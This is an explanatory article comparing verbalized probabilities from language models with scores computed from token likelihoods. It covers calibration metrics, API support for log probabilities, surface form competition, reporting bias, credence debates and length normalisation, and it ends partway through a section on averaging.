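# Reading probabilities from language models: asking for a number versus scoring token likelihood

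## Two ways to get a probability from a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. There are two ways to get a probability for a statement from such a model. One is to ask the model how probable the statement is and read the number it writes back. The other is to compute a number from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the statement. The two methods often give very different numbers.

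The choice between the two methods matters for a question-answering system that should abstain or pass the question to a person when its confidence is low. It also matters when a model makes forecasts that nobody can check yet, or supplies estimates for a risk analysis in place of a human expert.

### Tokens and the next-token distribution

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. "Sunburned" may be one token for one model and "sun" plus "burned" for another. Given a context, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. To produce text, software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large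 language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) calls P(token | context), the probability of a token given the context, the "fundamental unit" of what these models compute. Every probability obtained from a language model, including one that the model writes out in digits, comes directly or indirectly from this distribution.

Token probabilities can mean different things in a base model and in the chat model built from it. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so its probabilities approximate how such texts continue. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that people prefer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that this reward pushes probability towards the preferred answer rather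 than matching it to how often each possible answer occurs.

### One statement, two numbers

*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) tests four chat models on short everyday scenarios. In one of them, Nicole, who has pale and sensitive skin, wants a light tan. It is summer, there is a beach nearby, and she is bad at limiting her time in the sun. Suppose she sunbathes on the beach. How probable is it that she will get sunburned?

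Direct elicitation puts that question to the model in words. A shortened version of the prompt might run:

> Nicole has sensitive skin and tends to stay in the sun too long. Assume that she sunbathes on the beach. On a scale from 0 to 100, how probable is it that she will get sunburned? Reply with the number only.

If the model replies "85", its stated probability is 0.85, which many papers call verbalized confidence. The reply is sampled from the next-token distribution, so a second run may give 80 or 90. Orth and colleagues asked each question five times and found the answers fairly stable. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 depending on the model, the prompt and the kind of judgment. The token "85" also has its own probability, perhaps 0.3, which measures how likely the model is to give that reply and has no bearing on Nicole's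 skin.

For the sentence probability, nobody asks the model anything. Orth and colleagues write out the context, add the supposition after the word "Given", and end the prompt with "Consequence:". They then take the statement token by token and look up, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that stands there. With invented numbers:

| Token | Text before it | Probability |
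|---|---|---|
| She | the prompt | 0.40 |
| will | the prompt + "She" | 0.50 |
| get | the prompt + "She will" | 0.30 |
| sun | the prompt + "She will get" | 0.20 |
| burned | the prompt + "She will get sun" | 0.90 |

The chain rule of probability joins these into one number. For a prompt M and tokens w₁ to wₙ,

P(w₁ … wₙ | M) = P(w₁ | M) × P(w₂ | M, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | M, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

Here the product is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.0108, or about 1%. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, because the product for a long text becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. This is why software interfaces offer log probabilities ("logprobs") and papers report sentence scores as negative numbers (here the natural logarithm is about −4.53).

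So the same model can give 0.85 and 0.0108 for the same statement without inconsistency. The 0.85 is an estimate of the probability that the statement is true, given the scenario. The 0.0108 is the probability that exactly these words come next, given the prompt. The remaining probability, about 99%, is spread over all other continuations, many of which also describe Nicole burning, but in different words. A longer statement also tends to score lower because its probability multiplies more factors below 1.

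If the stated probability that Nicole will get sunburned is 85%, the stated probability that she will not should be 15%. The probabilities of the strings "She will get sunburned" and "She will not get sunburned" don't have to add up to 100%. Both can be near 0.01, or near 0.0001, because probability is spread over all possible text, not just these two strings.

The score also depends on which words are in the prompt and which are scored. Orth and colleagues scored the same content in a second form, as the whole conditional "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned", with only the context in the prompt. The product then includes the tokens of the "if" clause, so the score is lower when the model assigns a low probability to a mention of sunbathing, even if sunbathing would very likely lead to sunburn. They found only weak positive correlations between stated probabilities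 and sentence probabilities, so neither can substitute for the other.

### Readouts in between

Few studies compare a stated number with the probability of a full sentence. Most compare it with some other score, and readers cannot always tell from the score's name how it was obtained.

A first-token readout asks the model a question, as direct elicitation does, but uses the probabilities of the reply's possible first tokens instead of the written reply. The prompt gives Nicole's scenario and asks whether she will get sunburned, yes or no. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 as the first token, "No" 0.18, and everything else, such as "Probably" or "It", the remaining 0.10. The readout is 0.72, or 0.80 if the researcher divides by the total for "Yes" and "No". Hu and Levy used prompts of this type to ask whether a sentence was good English. Only one token is scored, so the wording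 and length of the statement no longer enter the product of token probabilities, although they are still in the prompt and can influence the reply. Many recent models write out reasoning before they reply, so the first token of the reply also depends on that reasoning. If the reasoning already points to "yes", the probability of "Yes" may be close to 1 even if the answer was very uncertain at the start.

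P(True) applies the same idea to an answer. The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, usually from the same model, and asks the model to classify the answer as true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True". Tian and colleagues write this as p(True | x, ŷ), where x is the question and ŷ the answer, and credit the method to earlier work by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues. The model is evaluating an existing answer, and may give a low score to one it has just written.

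The likelihood of a short answer is also computed with the chain rule, over a handful of tokens. Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", it is the probability that the model assigns to "Canberra" as the reply. A one-word answer can be worded in fewer ways than a sentence, so less probability is spread across paraphrases, and the number can look like the model's confidence that the answer is correct. But it is still the probability of the reply, not of its being correct, so a model that has thoroughly learned a mistake might assign 0.95 to "Sydney".

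Sampled answer frequency estimates the probability by counting instead of calculating it. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and uses the largest group's share as the score. If seven of ten replies name Canberra, in whatever phrasing, the score is 0.7. This approximates the total probability of all wordings of an answer, whereas the likelihood of a single string covers only one wording. Tian and colleagues used ten samples and had another language model judge which answers were equivalent. Doubling the number to twenty for GPT-3.5 did not meaningfully improve calibration. With ten samples, the score can only move in steps of 0.1, and it depends on the sampling settings. Tian and colleagues sampled from the full distribution for the GPT models but used the default setting for the Claude models, which draws only from the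 most probable tokens that together hold 70% of the probability. Cutting off the unlikely tokens will tend to raise the frequency of the leading answer.

Their paper's abstract contrasts verbalized confidence with the model's "conditional probabilities". These are frequencies of sampled answers, not products of token probabilities as a reader might assume, because most of the models studied did not expose token probabilities. The verbalized number also differs from the one in Nicole's case, because the model first produces its own answer and then states how probable it is that this answer is correct, in the same reply or in a second turn.

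| Score | Probability of what | Given what | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | the statement or answer being true, as a written number | a question about it | written replies |
| Sentence probability | every token of the statement | the text before each token | probabilities for text that the user supplies |
| First-token readout | "Yes" as the start of the reply | a question about the statement | probabilities of the first output token |
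| P(True) | "True" as the reply | a question and a proposed answer | the same, or repeated samples |
| Short-answer likelihood | every token of the answer | the question | probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| Sampled answer frequency | an answer in any wording | the question | many written replies |

### Calibration and ranking

Researchers test any of these scores on questions with known answers, comparing each score with whether the answer was correct. Scores can be good in two separate ways. They are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims scored at 70% are true. They rank well if correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

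A model answers ten questions and gets five right. It gives five of its answers a score of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a score of 0.8, and only one of those is right.

Expected calibration error, ECE, groups answers with similar scores, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers. In the 0.9 group accuracy is 0.8, a gap of 0.1. In the 0.8 group accuracy is 0.2, a gap of 0.6. Each group holds half of the answers, so ECE is 0.35, which is poor. (Definitions vary a little: Tian and colleagues describe theirs as an average squared error, so ECE values from different papers are not always comparable.)

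The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, without grouping them, where p is the score of an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better. The four right answers at 0.9 add 0.01 each, and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.8, the right answer adds 0.04, and the four wrong ones add 0.64 each. The sum over the ten answers is 3.45, so the Brier score is 0.345.

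AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 16 pairs, ties in 8 and scores lower in 1, so AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

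The next table adds two other ways of scoring the same ten answers.

| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.345 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Saying 50% every time gives a perfect ECE here but doesn't help the user judge which answers to trust. Tian and colleagues give the same warning and report other measures beside ECE for that reason. Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.8 with 0.2 completely fixes the calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same. Bad calibration can therefore often be corrected afterwards, using some questions with known answers to fit the correction. A bad ranking is harder to fix, since changing the numbers while keeping their order cannot improve it.

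A sentence probability of 0.0108 for a true statement is far too low to make sense as a degree of confidence, and scores like it produce a high ECE. It could still be higher than the scores of comparable false statements, which would raise the AUROC. A study that compares stated and sentence probabilities only by ECE can therefore make sentence probabilities look worthless when they only need rescaling.

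The "AUC" in Tian and colleagues is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where coverage is the share of questions the system answers when it starts with its most confident ones. In the example, accuracy is 80% if the system answers only the five questions with scores of 0.9, and 50% if it answers all ten. The curve rises when the model answers more questions correctly, whereas AUROC depends only on how the scores order right and wrong answers, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

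### Which models expose token probabilities

Anyone who can send a prompt and read the reply can get a stated probability, or sample many replies and count how often each answer appears. Token probabilities are available only if the provider returns them, and providers of the leading commercial models now return few or none.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither log probabilities nor custom sampling temperatures. Developers can still sample it repeatedly, but only at the temperature OpenAI has chosen. For the GPT-6 family more widely, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it and should return token probabilities with reasoning switched off. Reports about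 earlier models cast some doubt on this. In the user forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer reported that such requests to GPT-5.2 had begun to fail even without reasoning, and another that GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but an empty list of alternatives. Without the alternatives, developers can't compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from a single reply.

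Even where the feature works, it covers only part of the list. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, log probabilities apply to output tokens, with at most 20 alternatives at each position. This allows a first-token readout and the likelihood of an answer the model wrote, but not the likelihood of the sentence about Nicole, which the user supplies and the model never outputs. OpenAI used to provide log probabilities for arbitrary tokens, but Hu and Levy report that it withdrew them for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

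Anthropic offers an interface to its Claude models that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but the log probability field in its replies is always empty, according to Anthropic's Chinese-language page *OpenAI SDK 相容性*. Anthropic's English page, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, adds that the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields, so a researcher may get no error message explaining the missing numbers. The evidence for Google's Gemini is limited to a forum reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, which reported that the equivalent interface did not support log probabilities yet. That reply predates the current models and does not cover Google's own interface.

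Models with downloadable weights have none of these limits, because users run the models themselves and can inspect the whole distribution at every position. Orth and colleagues could compute both of Nicole's numbers because they used such models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Full sentence probabilities therefore come mostly from open-weight models and older commercial ones. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can compare only scores computed from written replies alone.

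## Why the probability of a sentence depends on its wording

A proposition is the claim a sentence makes, which can be true or false. Many sentences can assert the same proposition, and a language model gives each its own probability. The chain rule does not require those probabilities to be similar.

Take the prompt "Here is a fact about the body:" and three possible continuations, with invented numbers.

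| Sentence | Token probabilities | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|
| The heart pumps blood | 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.60 | 0.0018 |
| Blood is propelled by the heart | 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.001 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 | 0.00000048 |
| The liver pumps blood | 0.30 × 0.01 × 0.0005 × 0.50 | 0.00000075 |

The first two sentences make the same true claim, but the first is 3,750 times as probable. Most of the gap comes from the second sentence's unusual opening and verb ("propelled"), although it is also longer. The third sentence is false but is still more probable than the second.

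Real models show such gaps too. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 as a continuation of "The bar closed because", and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. These are natural logarithms, so the first continuation was about 55 times as probable as the second, although both are equally sensible reasons for a bar to close.

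*Apples to Apples?* (2026) finds no theoretical reason to expect a good model to give paraphrases roughly equal probabilities. The information content of a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a rarer wording carries more information even if the claim is unchanged. Some researchers have assumed that the probabilities should be close because paraphrases mean the same thing.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a string s as a sum over the messages m that its writer may have wanted to convey:

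P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

where g records whether the writer expressed the message grammatically. A message in this model fixes both a meaning and a choice among its phrasings. P(m) is the probability that somebody expresses the message, and it can outweigh everything else in the formula. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people on Earth write about one moon.

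### Being asserted and being true

Adding up the probabilities of all the paraphrases would remove the dependence on any single wording. If S(p) is the set of all sentences that assert the proposition p, the total is

P(next sentence asserts p | context) = Σ P(s | context), over all s in S(p).

The total probability of the sentences in S(p) is the probability that the text states p at this point. Nobody can list every member of S(p), but suppose the total for the heart pumping blood were 0.004. It is still practically certain that the heart pumps blood. The other 0.996 belongs to sentences about bones, lungs and skin, most of which are also true. The total is low because only one sentence can come next, so the probability is split among claims that can all be true together.

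How often people state something is a poor guide to how often it is true. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text with common knowledge. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. Phrases such as "her eyes" occurred almost 400 times as often as the same phrases with "spleen", although nearly everybody has eyes and a spleen. In the United States in 2006 there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often.

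They call this discrepancy reporting bias and trace it to two habits of writers. People leave out what their readers already know or can work out, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed of conversation. They also write about what interests them, so they rarely mention that a man has two legs. Text does convey obvious facts indirectly, since "Both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs, but such sentences do little to raise the probability a model assigns to "A man has two legs."

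Language models learn from such text. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) gives reporting bias as a reason why likelihood scores are poor at separating likely events from unlikely ones. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. But they tested the models by asking questions, and a model that knows what colour bananas usually are can still correctly predict that people seldom write it down.

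Popular falsehoods cause the opposite error, because people often write them down. Gordon and Van Durme used a program called Knext to extract general claims from text. It extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Treating these counts as degrees of confidence would give the second claim a probability of 28%. Some of the 126 may come from fiction, or from sentences where the program missed a "not". A good model of text has to give all such sentences some probability, because they occur.

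### A sentence and its negation

The probabilities of "She will get sunburned" and its negation did not have to add up to 1, and including every paraphrase of each does not change that. The sum that does equal 1 has a third term:

P(asserts p) + P(asserts not-p) + P(asserts neither) = 1.

The third term is usually by far the largest. Dividing each of the first two terms by their sum removes it and gives two numbers that add up to 1. But the number for p is the share of writers who assert p among those who assert either p or not-p, and reporting bias affects that share. In the web counts, "was late" occurs 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. Being late and being on time are nearly exact opposites, so this calculation would give a 94% probability of being late.

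Negative sentences have their own bias, because people tend to deny what others would expect. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a writer who mentions that a tree had no branches implies that trees usually have them. A negative statement can therefore be common in text because it is rarely true.

### Surface form competition

The same problem appears in multiple-choice tests. A common way to test a base model is to compute the probability of each listed answer after the question and count the most probable one as the model's choice. Holtzman and colleagues argued that this underrates models because different strings that express the same concept split its probability, an effect they named surface form competition. If "computer" is the listed answer, any probability the model gives to "PC" reduces the probability left for "computer", even though "PC" would be just as correct.

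The main example in "Surface Form Competition" asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is right but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little probability, so the model can give "puddle" a higher one. Another question asks which North American country has the most people. GPT-3 answers correctly when the options are "USA" and "Canada", but it gives "Canada" the higher probability when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

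The proposed remedy is domain conditional pointwise mutual information, PMI_DC. It compares the probability of an answer y after the question x with its probability after a short neutral text of the same kind:

PMI_DC(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain) ].

For these questions, x_domain was the neutral string "? the answer is:". In an invented example, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.00002 after the question and 0.0000001 after the neutral string, while "puddle" has 0.0004 and 0.00004. After the question, "puddle" is 20 times as probable as "whirlpool bath". But "whirlpool bath" is 200 times as probable after the question as after the neutral string, and "puddle" only 10 times, so PMI_DC selects "whirlpool bath".

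Holtzman and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 16 test sets. Depending on the model, PMI_DC was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of them. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the largest GPT-3 model answered 33.2% correctly using plain probability, 43.8% using average log probability per token and 58.0% using PMI_DC. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the ending of a passage, averaging reached 77.2% and PMI_DC only 53.5%. Another program had generated the wrong endings, and many of them read strangely even without the passage, a clue that dividing by the baseline discards.

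To show that competition was the cause, the researchers reversed the questions in COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. Instead of scoring two different reasons after "The bar closed because", they scored the same sentence, "the bar closed", after each reason. Because the scored text was the same each time, differences in wording could no longer affect the comparison through competition. The scores for the 3 AM and 3:30AM versions had been 4 log units apart, but both were about −12 after the reversal. The accuracy figures support the explanation less well than this example does. Plain probability was more accurate on the reversed questions than on the originals for four of the eight models, equally accurate for one, and less accurate for three, including the two largest.

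These results come from a time when researchers mostly tested base models without showing them the options. Many tests now list the options in the prompt with letters and score only the letter, which has few paraphrases that could take some of its probability. Researchers still use mutual information for base models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) lists it among current ways to score full-text answers, as the one that removes a model's bias towards options that are likely whatever the question.

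### When competition can change the answer

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit the possible damage without listing any synonyms. They add up the probabilities of the listed options. Whatever remains is the most that competing strings could have taken. Competition cannot have changed the model's choice if

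1 − (total probability of the options) < P(top option) − P(second option).

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, leaving 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for that meaning would be 0.45, still below 0.55. If the probabilities are instead 0.30 and 0.25, the remainder is 0.45 and the test is inconclusive. Synonyms of "puddle" may hold enough of the remainder to reverse the order, or it may all be on irrelevant strings such as "I don't know".

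Listing the options in the prompt and adding one or two solved examples moves nearly all the probability onto the options. With two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' choices. If competition had been the main obstacle, accuracy should have risen too. It rose for the instruction-tuned models FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, but the base models GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B were most accurate when the options held the least probability.

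A model's choice depends only on how the options compare with each other. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, showing the models the options without the question raised the options' total probability from about 0% to 67%, but raised accuracy only from 24% to 30%, where guessing gives 25%. Adding the question raised the total by 3 percentage points and accuracy by 12. The models can get the acceptable strings from the list of options, but they need the question to distinguish the right one from the others.

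Paraphrasing the options has the same limit. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by its most probable paraphrase, which raised the scores of right and wrong options almost equally. In one English test, the average log likelihood rose by 1.79 for wrong options and 1.50 for right ones, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. In a Spanish test, it rose by 1.71 for wrong options and 1.83 for right ones, and accuracy rose by 4.0 points. Whether accuracy rose or fell depended on how naturally the right and wrong answers happened to be worded in the original test.

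### What the repairs remove

The simplest way to control for other influences on a sentence's probability is to compare matched sentences. In the model of Hu and colleagues, a grammatical sentence and a version of it with one error express the same message, so the probability of that message, P(m), appears in both sentences' probabilities. If ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of possible errors, the grammatical sentence is about K/ε times as probable as the faulty one, whatever the value of P(m). Matched pairs can therefore show how well a model has learned grammar, while raw scores for unrelated sentences cannot. A true sentence and a false one can't be matched this closely because they express different messages. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" share their length, structure and most of their words, so the effects of these cancel.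 The remaining difference in probability reflects both how plausible each message is and how often people express it.

Dividing by a baseline likelihood, as PMI_DC does, removes the effect of a phrase's general rarity, so the score measures association between question and answer. The wrong answer "Sydney" would score well on the question about Australia's capital, since the mention of Australia makes it far more probable than usual. Wiegreffe and colleagues also note that an answer that suits many questions has a high baseline, which lowers its score even when it is right. In their experiments, PMI_DC always helped when the prompt left out the options, but usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest models. The ratio can also exceed 1, so it is not a probability.

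Sampled answer frequency comes closest to summing over paraphrases, and it also reduces reporting bias. Almost every reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" names a city, so it no longer matters how rarely people mention the subject. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are well calibrated by this measure on four sets of open-ended questions, although they were trained only to predict tokens. The method still needs a reliable way to judge which answers mean the same thing, and if a model has thoroughly learned a misconception, most of its samples will repeat it.

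### Are token probabilities degrees of belief?

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain is fairly sure it will rain. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why next-token probabilities are not credences. First, credences apply to propositions, while a model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are usually smaller than a sentence. Second, these probabilities measure how likely a token is to appear in a text, not how strongly someone believes a proposition.

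Hofweber and colleagues also object to the idea that base models have beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but a base model's internal states are defective only if they lead to bad predictions of text, and a false representation may predict text very well. They think training for truthfulness, for instance through human feedback, can change this standard, so a chat model might have beliefs.

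They do not conclude that token probabilities are useless for measuring credence. They propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of all replies that assent, as(p), and all that dissent, ds(p). The credence is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

This definition extends the first-token readout to every form of "yes" and "no", including longer ones. The wording of p is now in the question rather than in the string being scored, so their objection counts against sentence probability but doesn't rule out using token probabilities to measure credence in a proposition. The definition does not force cr(p) and cr(not-p) to add up to 1, since they come from two separate questions. Hofweber and colleagues regard a sum of 1 as a requirement of rationality, which a model may fail to meet.

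*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) considers nearly the same formula and rejects it. One objection is that the formula ignores other answers to the question, such as "Probably", "perhaps" and "unsure". If a model gives "Yes" 0.30, "No" 0.10 and "Probably" 0.50, the formula yields 0.75, but counting "Probably" as a yes would yield 0.89. It is unclear which figure, if either, is the model's credence. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out on purpose, so that researchers can check afterwards whether a model's hedging fits its credence. The other objection, that the probability now depends on the wording of the prompt instead of the statement, is harder to answer. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing but can produce different probabilities, and nothing in the formula favors either question.

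### Likelihood ratios as evidence

The best reply to these arguments is that a quantity can carry information about truth without being a degree of belief, just as a thermometer reading carries information about the weather without being a belief about it. The truth of a claim does make a difference to the text around it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked whether each reported event really happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false, but two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that tracks whether a text is reliable will therefore predict the rest of it better.

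A likelihood ratio can extract this information. The method scores the same sentence s in two contexts, one that presents it as true and one that presents it as false:

P(s | "The following statement is factually true:") / P(s | "The following statement is factually false:").

*Truth in Contrast* (2026) builds a measure of factual evidence from lead-ins like these, with five phrasings of each kind, and compares it with P(True). Odd wording lowers a sentence's probability in both contexts, so it affects their ratio less than it affects a plain sentence probability. Suppose "The heart pumps blood" has probability 0.003 after the first lead-in and 0.0004 after the second, and "Blood is propelled by the heart" has 0.0000008 and 0.0000001. The ratios are 7.5 and 8, although the two sentences' probabilities differ by a factor of thousands. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio multiplies the odds that the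 statement is true. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 8 gives a probability of 8/9, or 0.89.

That step assumes that the model's two contexts represent truth and falsehood, but they directly represent text that somebody has labelled true or false. Writers tend to pick well-known myths when they present a statement as false, and they may repeat a myth themselves when they present one as true. The ratio removes much of the effect of wording but still reflects the habits of the people who wrote the training text.

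Work on entailment shows how much those habits matter. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that a perfect model of text would reveal entailment through its probabilities alone, provided that writers follow Grice's principles. Such writers avoid redundancy and would hardly ever add "I have a cat" after "I have two cats", so a low probability should be a sign of entailment. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried this test on real models. It detected entailment well above chance, but on the broad test sets it worked only with its sign reversed, because entailed sentences were more probable. People repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In six kinds of text, between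 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them, compared with the theory's limit of a few in 100,000. The probabilities did contain information about meaning, but interpreting it correctly required checking it against known cases.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, use ratios to measure how a model's apparent beliefs change with evidence. In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. With c₁ and c₂ for the two authors and x for the evidence, the two quantities are

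expected update = log [ P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂) ]

observed update = log [ P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) ] − log [ P(c₁) / P(c₂) ].

Bayes' theorem requires the change in a model's log-odds between two hypotheses to equal the log-likelihood ratio of the evidence. If "Jane Austen" is a more common string than "William Shakespeare", that affects the log-odds before and after the evidence equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the change in log-odds and the log-likelihood ratio across many cases. Over 6,460 cases, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 for base models with up to about 15 billion parameters and rose with model size. The models' log-odds changed in the expected direction in 64% to 76% of cases, but only by about 30% to 48% as much as their own likelihoods implied.

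Imran and colleagues themselves doubt whether the probability of a string is a good stand-in for credence. Their coefficient also measures only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model could be perfectly coherent and wrong about everything. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) makes the same point about the coefficient, which it applies to models playing games, using both the beliefs a model states and beliefs decoded from its internal activity.

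Likelihood ratios can also come from asking a model for numbers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) has a model rate from 0 to 10 how typical a piece of evidence would be if the forecast event were going to happen, and again if it were not. The method adds 0.5 to each rating and uses the logarithm of the ratio of the results as the weight of the evidence. Ratings of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 8.5/2.5, which multiplies the odds of the event by 3.4. Asking the model for the logarithm of the ratio in a single step worked worse throughout, producing weights that were too large and often had the wrong sign.

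## How length and tokenisation change the probability of a sentence

Two statements can be equally plausible and equally common, yet one may get a far lower sentence probability because it has more tokens. A sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each of which is at most 1, so adding a token can never raise it. If each token has probability 0.5, a ten-token sentence has probability 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, and a twenty-token sentence has probability 0.5²⁰, about 0.000001. The longer sentence is about a thousand times less probable, even though its tokens are just as predictable.

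This effect, known as length bias, arises because the probabilities of all possible ten-token continuations add up to 1, and so do those of all twenty-token continuations. There are vastly more of the longer ones, so each must have a lower probability on average. Length bias is therefore not a fault in the model, but it causes errors when someone uses sentence probability to measure how likely a statement is to be true. "She will get sunburned or turn slightly pink" is true whenever "She will get sunburned" is true, so it is at least as likely to be true. But it starts with the same tokens and adds more, so its sentence probability can't be higher. If "and" replaces "or", the longer statement is less likely to be true, and length bias happens to rank the two correctly.

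### Averaging over tokens

The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the total over all tokens with an average. In the formulas below, P is the sentence probability and n is the number of tokens. The last column gives the values for "She will get sunburned", which had five tokens and an invented probability of 0.0108.

| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | log P | −4.53 |
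| Mean log probability | (log P) / n | −0.91 |
| Geometric mean | P^(1/n) | 0.40 |
| Perplexity | P^(−1/n) | 2.47 |
| Bits per byte | −(log₂ P) / number of bytes | 0.30 |

The geometric mean is the probability each token would need for the product to stay the same if all tokens had the same probability. Perplexity is its inverse. Mean log probability and the geometric mean rank sentences in the same order, and perplexity ranks them in reverse, so all three have the same AUROC once high perplexity counts as low confidence. Papers don't use these names consistently. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) uses "perplexity" for the mean log probability with its sign reversed, which would be 0.91 here instead of 2.47.

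Bits per byte divides by the size of the text instead of the number of tokens, so the score doesn't depend on how a model splits the text. An English letter, space or punctuation mark normally takes one byte, so the example has 22. Suppose a second model has "sunburned" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.18, which equals the first model's 0.20 × 0.90. The sentence probability is still 0.0108 and the bits per byte are still 0.30. The geometric mean drops from 0.40 to 0.32, because the same log probability is divided by four tokens instead of five. Averages per token are therefore poor for comparing models with different vocabularies.

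### The bias that averaging adds

Averaging gives higher scores to sentences that contain predictable tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 has a product of 0.02 and a geometric mean of 0.14. Adding three tokens with probability 0.95 each, such as the end of a stock phrase, lowers the product slightly, to 0.017, but raises the geometric mean to 0.44. With enough such tokens the mean would approach 0.95, although the probabilities of the two uncertain tokens have not changed.

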